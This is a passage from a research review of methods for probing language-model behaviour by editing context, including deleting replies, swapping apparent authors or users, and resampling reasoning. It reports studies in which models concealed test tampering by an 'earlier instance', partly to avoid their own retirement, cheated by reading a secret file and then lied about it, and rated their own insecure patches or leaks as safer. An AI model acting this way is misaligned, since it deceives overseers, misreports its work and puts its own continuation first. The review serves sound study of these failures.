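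More conditions would help separate these explanations. A researcher could keep "xx" and drop the announcement, or leave out the first exchange and present the question as new. They could also use the same neutral sentence in both conditions, such as "You have answered this question before." One existing control counts against "xx" explaining the whole effect. When the prompt credited the first answer to another model, hiding that answer made no significant difference, even though the hidden version still had a placeholder.

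### Whether a visible answer is a memory

Someone who wrote down an answer last week may also remember giving it and how unsure they were, even if the written copy is destroyed. A language model's only record of an earlier answer is the text in its context, so deleting that text leaves none.

A model recovers more from its visible history than a person does from a notebook, though. When the network processes "My answer is b" after the same question, it computes the same intermediate numbers as it did when it had just produced those words. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that a model forms a representation of its confidence while it answers, before anyone asks for a rating, and later uses it when asked how confident it is. The network can rebuild this representation when the answer is visible, so hiding the answer removes the representation as well as the letter.

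The network would compute the same state if a researcher had typed the "b", so the experiment measures the effect of an answer presented as the model's own. If a model reasoned before answering and the second context contains only its answer, the model has less information in the replay than it had when it first answered.

### Confidence in numbers and confidence in words

Kumaran and colleagues calculated confidence from scores instead of asking the models for it, and this difference matters. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. He later showed each model its answer and asked whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The models did not know this decision was coming when they gave their ratings.

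He used a score called AUROC to measure how well confidence predicts an outcome. For correctness, it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Stated confidence predicted the later decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average over 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format. Confidence calculated from token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

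Any graded signal might predict a decision based on it better than it predicts the truth, so Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the four models that did not reason before answering, the remainder still predicted the decision (median 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). This suggests that stated confidence partly measures how ready a model is to stand by its answer.

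Much of that readiness seems to arise once the model has given an answer. In Gemma 4 31B, a simple classifier applied to the network's internal numbers just after the answer predicted the later decision with a score of 0.94, but predicted correctness with a score of only 0.66. When applied at the end of the question, before the answer, it predicted the decision with a score of 0.68. Kumaran always displayed the answer at the decision stage, so these results don't show how hiding it would affect that readiness.

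A hidden-answer experiment can become circular if it uses a model's confidence rating to explain why the model kept its answer, because the rating may already reflect the model's tendency to keep it. The wording of the request for a rating can make this worse. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the prompt that asks for a rating shows the answer under the label "Your previous answer", so the model gives every rating with its answer visible.

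Token probabilities are a less useful alternative for models that reason before answering, because these models settle much of their uncertainty before the final token. In four of the seven comparisons Kumaran could make with such models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did. Sampling the answer many times, with new reasoning each time, avoids both problems but takes more compute.

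### The same task in one message or several

Longer conversations contain more to delete, and each part may depend on the others. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) compares giving a model a whole task at once with revealing it piece by piece. One task asks how long Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the gradual version, a simulated user first asks how long Jay will take to get ready for a snowball fight, then supplies at most one further fact per turn.

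The researchers ran 600 such instructions from six kinds of task on 15 models, ten times in each condition, for more than 200,000 conversations. Performance was on average 39% lower when the information arrived gradually. Splitting an instruction also rewords it, so they included a control that put all the pieces into one message as a list. Models kept 95% of their original performance on the list, so the rewording was not the main cause of the drop. The comparison favoured the gradual version, because the model often had several attempts and the conversation ended as soon as one was correct.

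The models mainly became less consistent. The score a model reached in its best tenth of runs fell by 16%, while the gap between its best and worst tenths more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. With one run per condition, a researcher could easily have found no effect or one twice the true size. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so the 39% figure is a poor guide to current models, but the same design can be used to test them.

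Another condition comes close to isolating the effect of the earlier turns. After a gradual conversation, the simulated user repeated every piece of the task in a final message, so the model had all the information together, as in the list, but with the earlier exchange still in its context. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 with the list, 59.1 in the gradual conversation and 76.6 after the final recap. The recap recovered about half of the loss. The earlier turns account for the remaining 14 points, but this comparison doesn't show whether the user's messages or the model's replies are responsible.

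### Deleting the model's replies

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took the maths problems from Laban and Hayashi's study and replaced the model's earlier replies with a placeholder, but kept the user's messages unchanged. Accuracy partly recovered. When they read the conversations that improved, they found that a detail the model had invented in an early reply could persist for several turns and lead to a wrong final answer.

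The study also tested real conversations, using four models from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2. Another model, GPT-5, compared each response with one based on the full history. Replacing every earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better responses than keeping the full text. Removing all the replies but keeping the user's messages lowered quality slightly, and deleting the whole history lowered it a lot. Keeping only the latest exchange was often enough, partly because 36.4% of the users' later messages needed no history.

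Deleted text can influence responses without changing their average quality. Responses based on summaries were about a quarter shorter, so the model's behaviour clearly changed even where the judged quality was the same. An edit can also improve some responses and worsen as many others, leaving the average unchanged. To find out whether a reply affected a particular behaviour, a researcher has to measure that behaviour.

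The main results also used histories from existing chat logs, mostly with ChatGPT, so a model like Qwen had another model's words in its assistant turns. When Huang and colleagues instead had each model write its own replies, dropping them from the history often made no difference to quality.

The researchers then used a judge model to look for harm, and found that in 104 of 729 turns (14%), GPT-5.2 had carried over something inappropriate from an earlier reply, such as a false fact or code that no longer fitted the request. To test whether the conversation's length alone caused these problems, they took the 96 turns in the three most common categories, replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and generated new responses. The problem disappeared in all 96 turns.

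That result is less impressive than it looks. The researchers picked those turns because they had gone wrong, and some would have gone right on a second attempt with the original history, so the researchers needed to rerun the original history too. A response can also hardly carry over a false claim from a deleted reply. The experiment makes length an unlikely cause, but it doesn't show that models give more weight to their own words than to anyone else's.

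The filler also affected the responses. In one, GPT-5.2 wrote that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies" and apologised. Every way of removing a reply leaves a trace, such as nonsense, a placeholder or two user messages in a row. If two different replacements have the same effect, the cause is more likely to be the deleted content than the replacements.

A researcher who deletes a message from the middle of a conversation also has to decide whether to keep the messages after it. Suppose the user of the file-deleting agent mentions a deadline in the second message, and the agent replies that it will work quickly because time is short. If the researcher deletes the user's message but keeps the reply, the context still includes the information that time is short, so the edit measures only the message's direct influence. To measure its total influence, which can be large even when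 the direct influence is almost zero, the researcher has to delete everything after the message as well and rerun the conversation from that point.

### Estimating the weight of every passage

All these experiments test a part of the context that someone already suspects is the cause. When the context contains a hundred sentences and no obvious cause, a researcher can delete each sentence in turn, which takes a hundred tests. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) proposed deleting many randomly chosen sentences at once and working out afterwards which ones mattered.

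Divide the context into d passages, and let vᵢ be 1 if passage i stays and 0 if it goes. For each random selection, the method keeps the original response R fixed and computes the probability that the model would produce it from what is left. It then fits the formula

ln[P(R | v) / (1 − P(R | v))] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which, unlike a probability, isn't limited to values between 0 and 1. Each weight wᵢ estimates how much passage i raises the log-odds of the response. Each passage has a 50% chance of being in each selection, so the method compares selections with and without it while the rest of the context varies.

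With fewer tests than passages, many sets of weights would fit equally well. The method therefore uses LASSO, a form of regression that minimises the squared error plus a penalty,

λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This pushes most weights to exactly zero, which makes sense if only a few passages matter. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 random deletions were enough to pick out the two that were mainly responsible.

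Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on question answering and summarization with two small open models. It found influential passages more reliably than the model's attention weights or the similarity between passage and response did. When the researchers hid a malicious instruction in a document, the method ranked it as the most influential passage more than 95% of the time. The method looks for passages that caused a statement, whether or not they support it, so it can find a sentence that the model misread.

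The formula needs the probability of a given response, which providers of closed models often withhold. A researcher can use the rate of a behaviour over repeated runs instead, but testing just 32 deletions with 50 runs each takes 1,600 runs. The formula also assumes that each passage has the same effect whatever else is present.

### When every deletion looks harmless

Removing one line at a time can miss a cause that appears more than once in the history. Suppose the agent deletes the file 30% of the time when it can read at least one of two lines about the deadline, and 10% of the time when it can read neither. Removing either line alone leaves the rate at 30%, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters. Removing both lowers the rate to 10%.

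Random deletions do better here because a quarter of them remove both lines. Removing both lowers the rate from 30% to 10%, a difference of 1.35 in log-odds, and the fitted formula gives each line half of that, about 0.68. The formula divides the credit correctly, but it wrongly predicts that removing only one line will lower the rate.

This method also fails when there are more copies. If five lines mention the deadline, each one makes a difference only when the other four are gone, which happens in one selection out of 16. Each line's weight shrinks to 0.08, which the penalty may well reduce to zero. All five lines are deleted in only one selection out of 32, so a sample of 32 selections has a 36% chance of never including that case. If it doesn't, the deadline would look irrelevant however carefully the researcher fitted the weights.

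By contrast, removing parts of the history one at a time exaggerates their total effect when they only work together. If the agent deletes the file only when it reads both a deadline and a warning about disk space, removing either one removes the whole effect. Each seems fully responsible, and the two effects measured this way add up to twice the real one.

Deleting a passage may have little effect if the same information appears elsewhere. Such repetition is common in conversations and documents. Models restate requests before answering them, and users quote replies back. The response itself can also contain a copy, and ContextCite leaves earlier sentences of the response in place when it examines a later one. If the response has already mentioned that the deadline is Friday, deleting the source of that fact will barely affect a later sentence that relies on it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues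 support their assumption that few passages matter by counting those whose removal changes the response's probability by at least a factor of two, but this count misses passages that have duplicates.

A researcher can get around this by grouping passages by content and deleting every mention of the deadline at once, including any in the model's own replies. It also helps to start with no mentions and add the lines back one at a time. In the two-line example, adding back either line alone raises the rate from 10% to 30%. Removing one line shows whether it is necessary for the behaviour given the rest of the context, and adding it back alone shows whether it is enough without the other copies.

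## Swapping the apparent author, actor or reader of a text

Deleting a model's reply removes both the words and the fact that the model wrote them. A researcher can study authorship by itself by keeping the words and changing who appears to have written them. With the file-deleting agent, they might present the deletion as either the model's own action or someone else's, then ask the model how risky it was.

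Researchers can change a text's apparent author by stating who wrote it, as in "you wrote this" or "another model wrote this", or by moving the text from a user turn to an assistant turn, so that the role label implies the author. Stating who wrote a piece of work often barely changes how a model rates it, but moving the work between turns can change the rating a lot. Researchers can also change who took part in an event that the context describes, or keep the author the same and change the apparent reader by altering what the context reveals about the user.

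### Rating the same work in different turns

Khullar and colleagues define self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to rate an action as more correct or less risky when the conversation implies that the model took it. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In the baseline, the work being rated appeared in a user turn in a new context. In the previous-turn condition, it appeared in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn condition, the model produced the work and rated it in a single reply.

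In one test, the models rated the correctness of patches, or code changes, for real software problems from 0 to 10. The software's own tests showed which patches worked. AUROC, the score Kumaran used for confidence, here measures how reliably working patches get higher ratings than broken ones. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same-turn condition. The chance of ranking a broken patch above a working one therefore rose from about 1% to as much as 11%. This happened because ratings of broken patches rose more than ratings of working ones. These figures are for one model on one task, not an average over all ten.

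The bias can also change decisions. The researchers planted comments in the code that told the model to write something insecure, and kept only the patches where it did. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation implied that it had written the patch itself. In a simulated email task, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. The opposite reversal was 5 to 10 times rarer. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer did not consistently reduce the bias.

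### When the work really is the model's own

The bias was strongest for on-policy text, meaning text that the model produced or plausibly would produce at that point. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even with the patches in an assistant turn. That comparison changes the judge as well as the authorship, so Claude Sonnet 4 might have been the steadier judge, but Khullar and colleagues found the same pattern across many pairs of judge and author.

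A network processes its own words the same way it processes identical words that someone else pasted in, so the extra leniency has to come from something in the text, such as its style or how probable the model finds it. GPT-5 separated its good and bad patches almost perfectly when they appeared in a user turn, so an inability to spot its own mistakes would not explain the result. A later section covers whether models can detect text they did not write.

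The results are mixed for off-policy text, which the model would not have produced. An earlier paper on the bias, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports that models forced to click a phishing link rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation. Khullar and colleagues also gave models fixed essays that the models had not written. Three of the ten rated the essays up to 0.74 points less harmful when the essays appeared to be their own. The other seven rated them more harmful, and Gemma 3 27B did so by 2.42 points.

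A developer who tests a self-reviewing agent on a fixed set of other people's patches could therefore measure an AUROC of 0.99 and deploy an agent that performs much worse on its own work. The developer can easily fix this by copying the agent's patch into a user turn in a new context and asking for the rating there.

Self-attribution bias differs from self-preference, which means favouring one's own text over other texts. A model might prefer its own text because that text is better, whereas self-attribution bias means judging the same text differently depending on its apparent author. The two need not occur together or in every task. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found little or no self-preference when four models revised text of known authorship to meet checkable instructions.

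### Stating the author in words

Khullar and colleagues also kept insecure patches in the user turn and changed only the sentence saying who wrote them. For a given model, the average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on the 10-point scale, whether the prompt attributed the patches to that model, another model or nobody.

Other tests of stated authorship gave similar results. In an experiment described in *The Quiet Bundling*, two coding agents graded 25 pieces of Python code, randomly labelled as the work of Claude, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), a human programmer or nobody in particular. The experiment found no meaningful evidence that the agents favoured their own company's label. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which Claude models rated transcripts after being told that Claude had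 written them. This changed the ratings given by Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 by less than 0.2 points out of 10, but the older Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism.

One possible reason is that a statement of authorship in the user's message is only a claim, and the position of the text contradicts it. If a user pastes in some code and tells the model "you wrote this", the conversation contains no turn in which the model wrote it. Stated authorship can still matter. In the hidden-answer experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, crediting Gemma's first answer to another model removed the effect of showing it. A null result from changing the stated author therefore doesn't show that authorship is irrelevant, and a researcher should also try moving the text to a different turn.

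### What else changes when text moves

Moving text between turns changes more than its apparent author. In the baseline for the code test, the user presents "a proposed code patch". In the computer-use tests, the baseline asks about a hypothetical action, while the other conditions ask about one the model has apparently taken. Someone might judge a completed deletion differently from one they could still prevent, whoever was responsible. The researcher can remove this difference by describing the action as completed in both contexts.

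A swap may also change the number of turns. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) measured how strongly eight models showed human-like reasoning errors, with and without a neutral user turn, unrelated to the error, before the question. The extra turn increased the measured bias in seven models and reduced it in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For Llama 3.1 8B the increase was about a quarter of the original bias. Because the effect varies between models, subtracting a standard amount would not correct for it. It is safer to give both contexts the same number of turns, adding a neutral one where necessary.

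Using another author's work as a control deals with much of what remains. Let R be the average rating. The part of the bias that depends on the work being the model's own is

[R(own work, assistant turn) − R(own work, user turn)] − [R(other's work, assistant turn) − R(other's work, user turn)].

Suppose a model's rating of its own patches rises from 5 to 7 when they move from a user turn to an assistant turn, and its rating of another model's patches rises from 5 to 5.6. The move accounts for 0.6 points of the 2-point rise, and the other 1.4 points are specific to the model's own patches. This subtraction assumes that the move affects both sets of patches equally. If the other model's patches already score 9.5 in the user turn, they have almost no room to rise, and the subtraction will overstate the effect of authorship.

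### Which role a model relies on

A role label can also change how much a model relies on a piece of information. Studies of whether models give in to users often can't isolate this effect, because one side of the conversation contains more evidence or the model already favours one answer. Pan, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, avoided both problems by using arbitrary facts. For example, the user might say that x is 12 and the assistant that x is 47, and the user then asks for the value of x. Each role supplies equally many facts and comes last equally often, so a preference for recent text can't be mistaken for a preference for one role.

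The score is

(N_user − N_assistant) / (N_user + N_assistant),

where N_user and N_assistant count the answers that match each side. It runs from −1, when the model always follows the assistant's turns, to +1, when it always follows the user's. Answers that match neither are left out. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored close to +0.8, which means that they chose the user's version about 90% of the time. Across 52 models, most of those trained to follow instructions leaned towards the user. Reasoning models were close to neutral, and so were base models, which have had no training as assistants.

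This suggests that the bias comes from later training, and Pan and colleagues tested that directly on two small open models. Training the models on people's preferences between responses increased the bias towards the user, while training them on worked reasoning reduced it. The version published in 2026 also showed that a bias trained using arbitrary facts carried over to debates about philosophy and policy.

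For a model like GPT-4o, then, moving a fact from the user's turn to the assistant's makes the model less likely to rely on it. This result concerns which of two conflicting facts a model repeats. Self-attribution bias concerns how a model judges a piece of work, so the two findings do not contradict each other, and a researcher cannot use either to predict the other.

A model's existing leanings can also outweigh the role label. *Model vs. User* (2026) describes tests in which the user and the assistant pushed three open models towards opposite values, such as universalism and power. The value that the models already favoured won in 39 of 48 cases, whichever side argued for it. If the user always argues for the popular opinion, a researcher could mistake the model's existing preference for deference to the user, so the researcher should test each pair of opinions again with the sides swapped.

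### A note from an earlier instance

To change who did something before the conversation began, a researcher has to edit the account of it. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026) did this while investigating why models sometimes behave suspiciously. They asked DeepSeek R1 0528, an open-weight reasoning model, to take a short maths test. Its files included a note from "a previous instance", meaning an earlier run of the same model. According to the note, that instance had replaced the real questions with trivial ones so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons, and had then hidden what it did. When R1 submitted its answers, it was asked on a form whether it had noticed anything suspicious. It answered "no" in 46.9% of runs, which the researchers counted as deception.

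R1 might have answered "no" honestly if it thought the question did not cover the notes file. As a control, the researchers changed the note to say that the earlier instance had tampered with the test for fun. R1 then hid the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs, so it evidently understood that the file was relevant. The supposed author had not changed, so the control also shows that a note from an earlier instance was not enough by itself to make R1 hide the tampering, and that R1 also needed a reason it found persuasive.

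In its chain of thought, R1 often wrote that it was the same model as the previous instance and should therefore act consistently with it. These sentences tended to appear after several paragraphs of indecision and seemed to settle the decision. To test whether this reasoning mattered, the researchers changed the tamperer to a whistleblowing developer and kept the concern about weapons. R1's deception rate fell from 46.9% to 7.4%. In the other models they tested, the rate fell by at most half. If R1 had mainly objected to weapons, changing the tamperer should have made much less difference.

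R1 might instead trust a note from itself more than one from a developer. To check this, the researchers counted how often its reasoning expressed doubt about the note's validity. This happened in 12.2% of runs when the note was attributed to the earlier instance and 16.6% when it was attributed to the developer. A difference of about 4 points is far too small to explain a fall of almost 40, and Singh and colleagues conclude that it rules out the trust explanation. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the count includes only doubts that R1 wrote down, and R1 could believe both notes equally but give more weight to the earlier instance's judgement about what was right.

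The swap may also have changed more than the tamperer's identity. The earlier instance had faced the same form and answered "no", which gave R1 a precedent for the exact decision it had to make. A developer doesn't take the test, so it sets no such precedent. A closer comparison would make the tamperer an earlier test-taker from a different model family, which would change the identity but keep the precedent.

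The researchers then edited the reasoning instead of the note. They restarted R1 just before its first sentence about the note's author and let it continue, rejecting and redrawing every new sentence on that subject. The deception rate fell from 46.9% to 33.0%. These sentences therefore contributed, but removing them had only about a third of the effect of changing the tamperer. The note was still in the context, and R1 could respond to its author without writing about that author. A matching control edit would reject the same number of sentences on another subject.

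They also resampled R1 50 times before and after each sentence in two runs. In one run, the sentence with the largest effect pointed out that the previous instance had already done the tampering. It raised the deception rate by about 21 percentage points, but this is weak support because it is the largest of many noisy estimates.

The note originally ended, "I hope you understand why I did this." R1's deception rate fell sharply when the researchers deleted that sentence, and also when they replaced it with one that expressed doubt and told the reader to decide for itself. With the replacement, the rate fell in every model when the earlier instance was the tamperer, but stayed about the same when the developer was. R1's consistency with its earlier self therefore depended partly on the note's appeal for understanding, and the 46.9% may not apply to notes without one.

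Singh and colleagues also varied the reason for the tampering and its source together. All three models in this test mostly reported the tampering when the reason was weak, such as a dislike of the test's format. They concealed it more often when the reason was to prevent weapons use or the model's own retirement. R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, another open-weight model, concealed it more for an earlier instance than for a whistleblower. DeepSeek v3.2 generally did the opposite, but this changed with the reason. The researchers had little confidence that they could predict its behaviour for a new combination of reason and source, even in such a simple setting.

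### Questions in the first and third person

Asking a model about its own suspicious run can produce a misleading answer. Kimi K2 Thinking was supposed to find a secret number by guessing, but it often cheated by reading the number from a file. When Singh and colleagues asked at the end of such runs whether its solution was legitimate, it said yes in 16 of 20 cases. When they instead put a whole run into a single user message and asked about it in the third person, the model never called the solution legitimate.

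With only 20 answers, the true first-person rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%, but even the low end is far above zero. The third-person answers show that the model could recognise the cheating as illegitimate. Singh and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that the model had rationalised its own conduct.

The model could also have been defending itself without believing what it wrote. When the researchers told it that they had no logs and would disqualify models that had cheated, it falsely claimed in 4 of 20 cases to have used binary search, which narrows down the number by repeated guesses. The ordinary question didn't include this threat, but a model might still defend a solution it has just submitted.

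The comparison also changes both the wording of the question and the turns before it. The model is asked about "your" solution after its own turns, but about someone else's solution after a transcript pasted into a user turn. Testing each wording after both the original turns and the pasted transcript would separate the two effects, using four contexts. Stated authorship made little difference to code ratings, so the turns probably matter more than the pronoun here, but the two existing conditions can't confirm this.

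The gap doesn't appear with every question. In another task, Kimi K2.5 added warnings to an investor email after discovering that the company helped a government to monitor an ethnic minority. When the researchers asked it to rank possible motives, it most often put human rights first, whether it was discussing the run as its own or reading it as an outsider. This agreement makes it less likely that the ranking is just a flattering account of the model's own behaviour. The ranking could still be wrong, because the model could be mistaken in the same way about itself and others.

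### Changing who the user is

The reader's identity can affect a model's behaviour even when it is irrelevant to the task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, puts a logged-in user's email address into the context. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) used this to present Claude with 280 users, in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the general public. They also added the user's name and occupation to Claude's saved notes.

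The invented people in AI had the same names as the members of the public, so comparing those two groups isolates the effect of the employer. Comparing the invented people in AI with the well-known people, who had the same employers, isolates the effect of recognising a name. Each user gave Claude the same items, about 100 per task. Claude had to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade a response, and answer requests that might be harmful.

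When the user appeared to be a well-known person in AI, Claude Sonnet 5 was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had predicted, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve the problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave grades 0.11 points lower out of 10. Invented people at the same organisations produced smaller shifts in the same direction. These averages are tiny, but some names had much larger effects. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the model's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points and its suspicion of borderline requests fell by 7.3 points. These results show how a model responds to a name and are not evidence about the person.

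Askell was an extreme case among 280 identities, so the follow-up is more convincing than the initial result. The researchers compared her with two invented Anthropic employees and two ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence was lower for her than for the ordinary users in 22 models, significantly so in 16, and no model showed a significant shift the other way. The names with the largest effect vary between models. When the researchers ran all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, produced the largest overall shift and Askell ranked 45th.

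A description of a user's expertise can't stand in well for a recognised name. When the researchers gave invented users a job testing Claude for misaligned behaviour, its confidence fell as it did with famous names, sometimes by more. But in 48% of its responses to some of these users, Claude discussed in its reasoning whether it was being evaluated, compared with 1.5% in the main experiment. Turning reasoning off also weakened the effect of the job description much more than the effect of a famous name. Two edits can therefore produce the same change in behaviour through apparently different mechanisms.

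The effects of the apparent author and reader can also interact. When the prompt attributed a response to Claude, Claude graded it lower for users who appeared to be well-known people in AI than for other users. Attributing the response to GPT or to "an AI model" reduced this gap but did not eliminate it. The measured effect of changing only the author may therefore depend on who appears to be asking. Zhong and colleagues mostly measured answers to fixed prompts, so it is unclear how much a user's identity would affect a long task such as the one that ended with the deleted file. To be safe, a researcher replaying that run should keep the original user's details in every context and make sure the software doesn't add the researcher's own email address.

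## Rewinding a response and sampling it again

The edits so far change what a model reads before it responds. A researcher can also keep that input the same, go back to a chosen point in the model's response, and let it continue from there many times. This method, called resampling, shows how far the outcome was already settled at that point, which a single transcript cannot show.

### Twenty questions

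*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrated the idea with a game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, then tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits. A player who had picked an object at the start would name the same one every time.

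Later experiments support this. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models each choose a secret word and respond to guesses. After four turns, they copied the conversation several times. In one copy they asked for the word, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular word, drawn from five candidates that fitted the clues. When the software discarded the models' private reasoning between turns, the models confirmed the word they had revealed, and no other, in only 2% to 12% of games. This rose to 82% to 98% when the software kept the reasoning, where a model could write down its word.

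A word the model has chosen can't carry over to the next turn unless it appears in the context. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) uses "deferred commitment" to mean the error of treating a model's later report of a choice as evidence that it had already chosen.

A transcript can be consistent even if no choice was made beforehand. In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) simulated a number-guessing game with two hosts. One had a fixed secret number, while the other had none and scored each guess against a random number that fitted its earlier answers. A simulated player needed 5.92 guesses on average against either host.

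Contradictory answers don't prove that a model never chose an object. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o up to 250 yes-or-no questions about an object it had supposedly chosen, and it contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games. But when they told it the object at every step, it still contradicted itself in 158. Most of the contradictions could therefore come from mistakes in comparing objects.

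A model's written reasoning can settle the outcome early in a response. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) reports that the answer becomes stable before the model starts to write it, even when the answer is wrong. Resampling can show which sentences moved the model towards that answer.

### Cutting a run before a sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured the effect of each sentence in a chain of thought as follows.

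1. Choose a sentence S and cut the run just before it.
2. Let the model continue to the end 100 times. Each continuation begins with a new sentence T in place of S.
3. Cut the original run just after S, so that S stays, and let the model continue another 100 times.
4. From the continuations that replaced S, drop those in which T means much the same as S.
5. Compare how often each final answer occurs in the two sets.

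In the fourth step, a separate model turned each sentence into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The researchers treated S and T as different if their lists were less similar than the median for all pairs of sentences in the data.

Cutting after one sentence is the same as cutting before the next, so each set of continuations can be used to study both sentences. The method still takes a lot of compute. The responses in this study averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so resampling every sentence of one response 100 times takes roughly 30 million tokens.

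The researchers used a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and ten maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. On a problem the model always solves, no sentence can visibly change the answer. They analysed one correct and one incorrect response to each problem.

An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. This can miss the importance of a plan. In one problem, the model must work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplies the five digits by four and gets 20, but the correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three binary digits. Suppose it then decides to check its answer another way. If the researcher makes it answer then, it will probably still give 20, so the decision will look unimportant, even though the model could have found the mistake by continuing.

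Forced answers made calculations look most important, while resampling gave the highest scores to sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, such as those beginning with "Wait". A calculation may be necessary for the answer and still have little effect when resampled, because the earlier plan makes the model likely to produce the same calculation again.

### Putting a number on the effect

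Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, used the same measure to study models' decisions. They define

importance(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ].

Here A is the outcome when S stays, A′ is the outcome when the model replaces it, and T ≉ S means the replacement, T, differs in meaning from S. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q. It is the sum of P(a) × ln[P(a)/Q(a)] over all outcomes a.

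To see how this works, suppose the file-deleting agent writes in its reasoning, "There is no time to ask for permission." It deletes the file in 60 of the 100 continuations that keep this sentence. Of the 100 that start just before it, 60 begin with a paraphrase, and the agent deletes the file in 36 of them. The other 40 begin with something different, and it deletes the file in 12 of those. The two rates to compare are therefore 30% without the sentence and 60% with it:

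0.3 × ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) = −0.208 + 0.392 = 0.184.

If the researcher had kept the paraphrases, the rate without the sentence would have been 48% and the importance only 0.03.

The measure does not show the direction of an effect. If the agent deleted the file in 40% of continuations with the sentence and 70% without it, the importance would again be 0.184, even though the sentence would now make deletion less likely. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) proposes a signed measure, based on how much a step shifts the model from what it would otherwise be expected to do. With only two outcomes, the difference between the rates is signed and easier to understand. The divergence is more useful with several outcomes. However, it becomes infinite if an outcome occurs without the sentence but never with it, so small samples need a correction.

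Because the measure can never be negative, random variation also inflates it. With two outcomes and 100 continuations on each side, a sentence with no effect gets an importance of about 0.01 on average. With six outcomes that are all fairly common, the figure is about 0.05. Dropping the paraphrases leaves fewer continuations and raises both figures.

### Ideas that come back

Removing a sentence does not stop the model from writing the same thing later. Suppose that in 20 of the 40 continuations that began differently, the agent still decides a few sentences later that it has no time to ask. It deletes the file in 10 of those 20. In the other 20, the idea never returns, and the agent deletes the file in 2. The 30% rate is an average of 50% and 10%, so it hides most of the idea's effect.

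Macar and colleagues therefore measured a sentence's resilience. After each cut, they searched the new continuation for the sentence closest in meaning to the one they had removed. If it was similar enough, they cut the run there and sampled again. The resilience score is the number of rounds the idea survived.

They also defined a stricter measure of importance, which uses only continuations where the idea never reappears. In the example, this compares 10% with 60% and raises the importance from 0.18 to 0.55.

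The stricter measure is more open to confounding. In the basic procedure, the researcher decides where to cut and then counts every continuation with a different next sentence. The stricter measure selects continuations by what the model wrote later, and the selected continuations may differ in other ways. For example, an agent that never says it is short of time may have found another way to free up disk space and had no reason to consider deleting the file. The researcher would then wrongly attribute the effect of the agent's new plan to the absence of the sentence.

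The problem is worst for sentences that nearly describe the outcome. For example, a response that never contains a plan to threaten someone will rarely end in a threat. A researcher can avoid selecting whole runs by resampling each matching sentence as it appears, as Singh and colleagues did with DeepSeek R1's sentences about the note's author.

Even removing an idea completely may have no effect if the model can reach the same result another way. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting a step and three other ways of altering it had very similar effects on the outcome. The researchers attributed this to redundancy, since a model can recover the correct answer from its other steps. A low score therefore shows that the model could do without a step, but the model may still have used it in the original run.

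### Sentences about survival in a blackmail scenario

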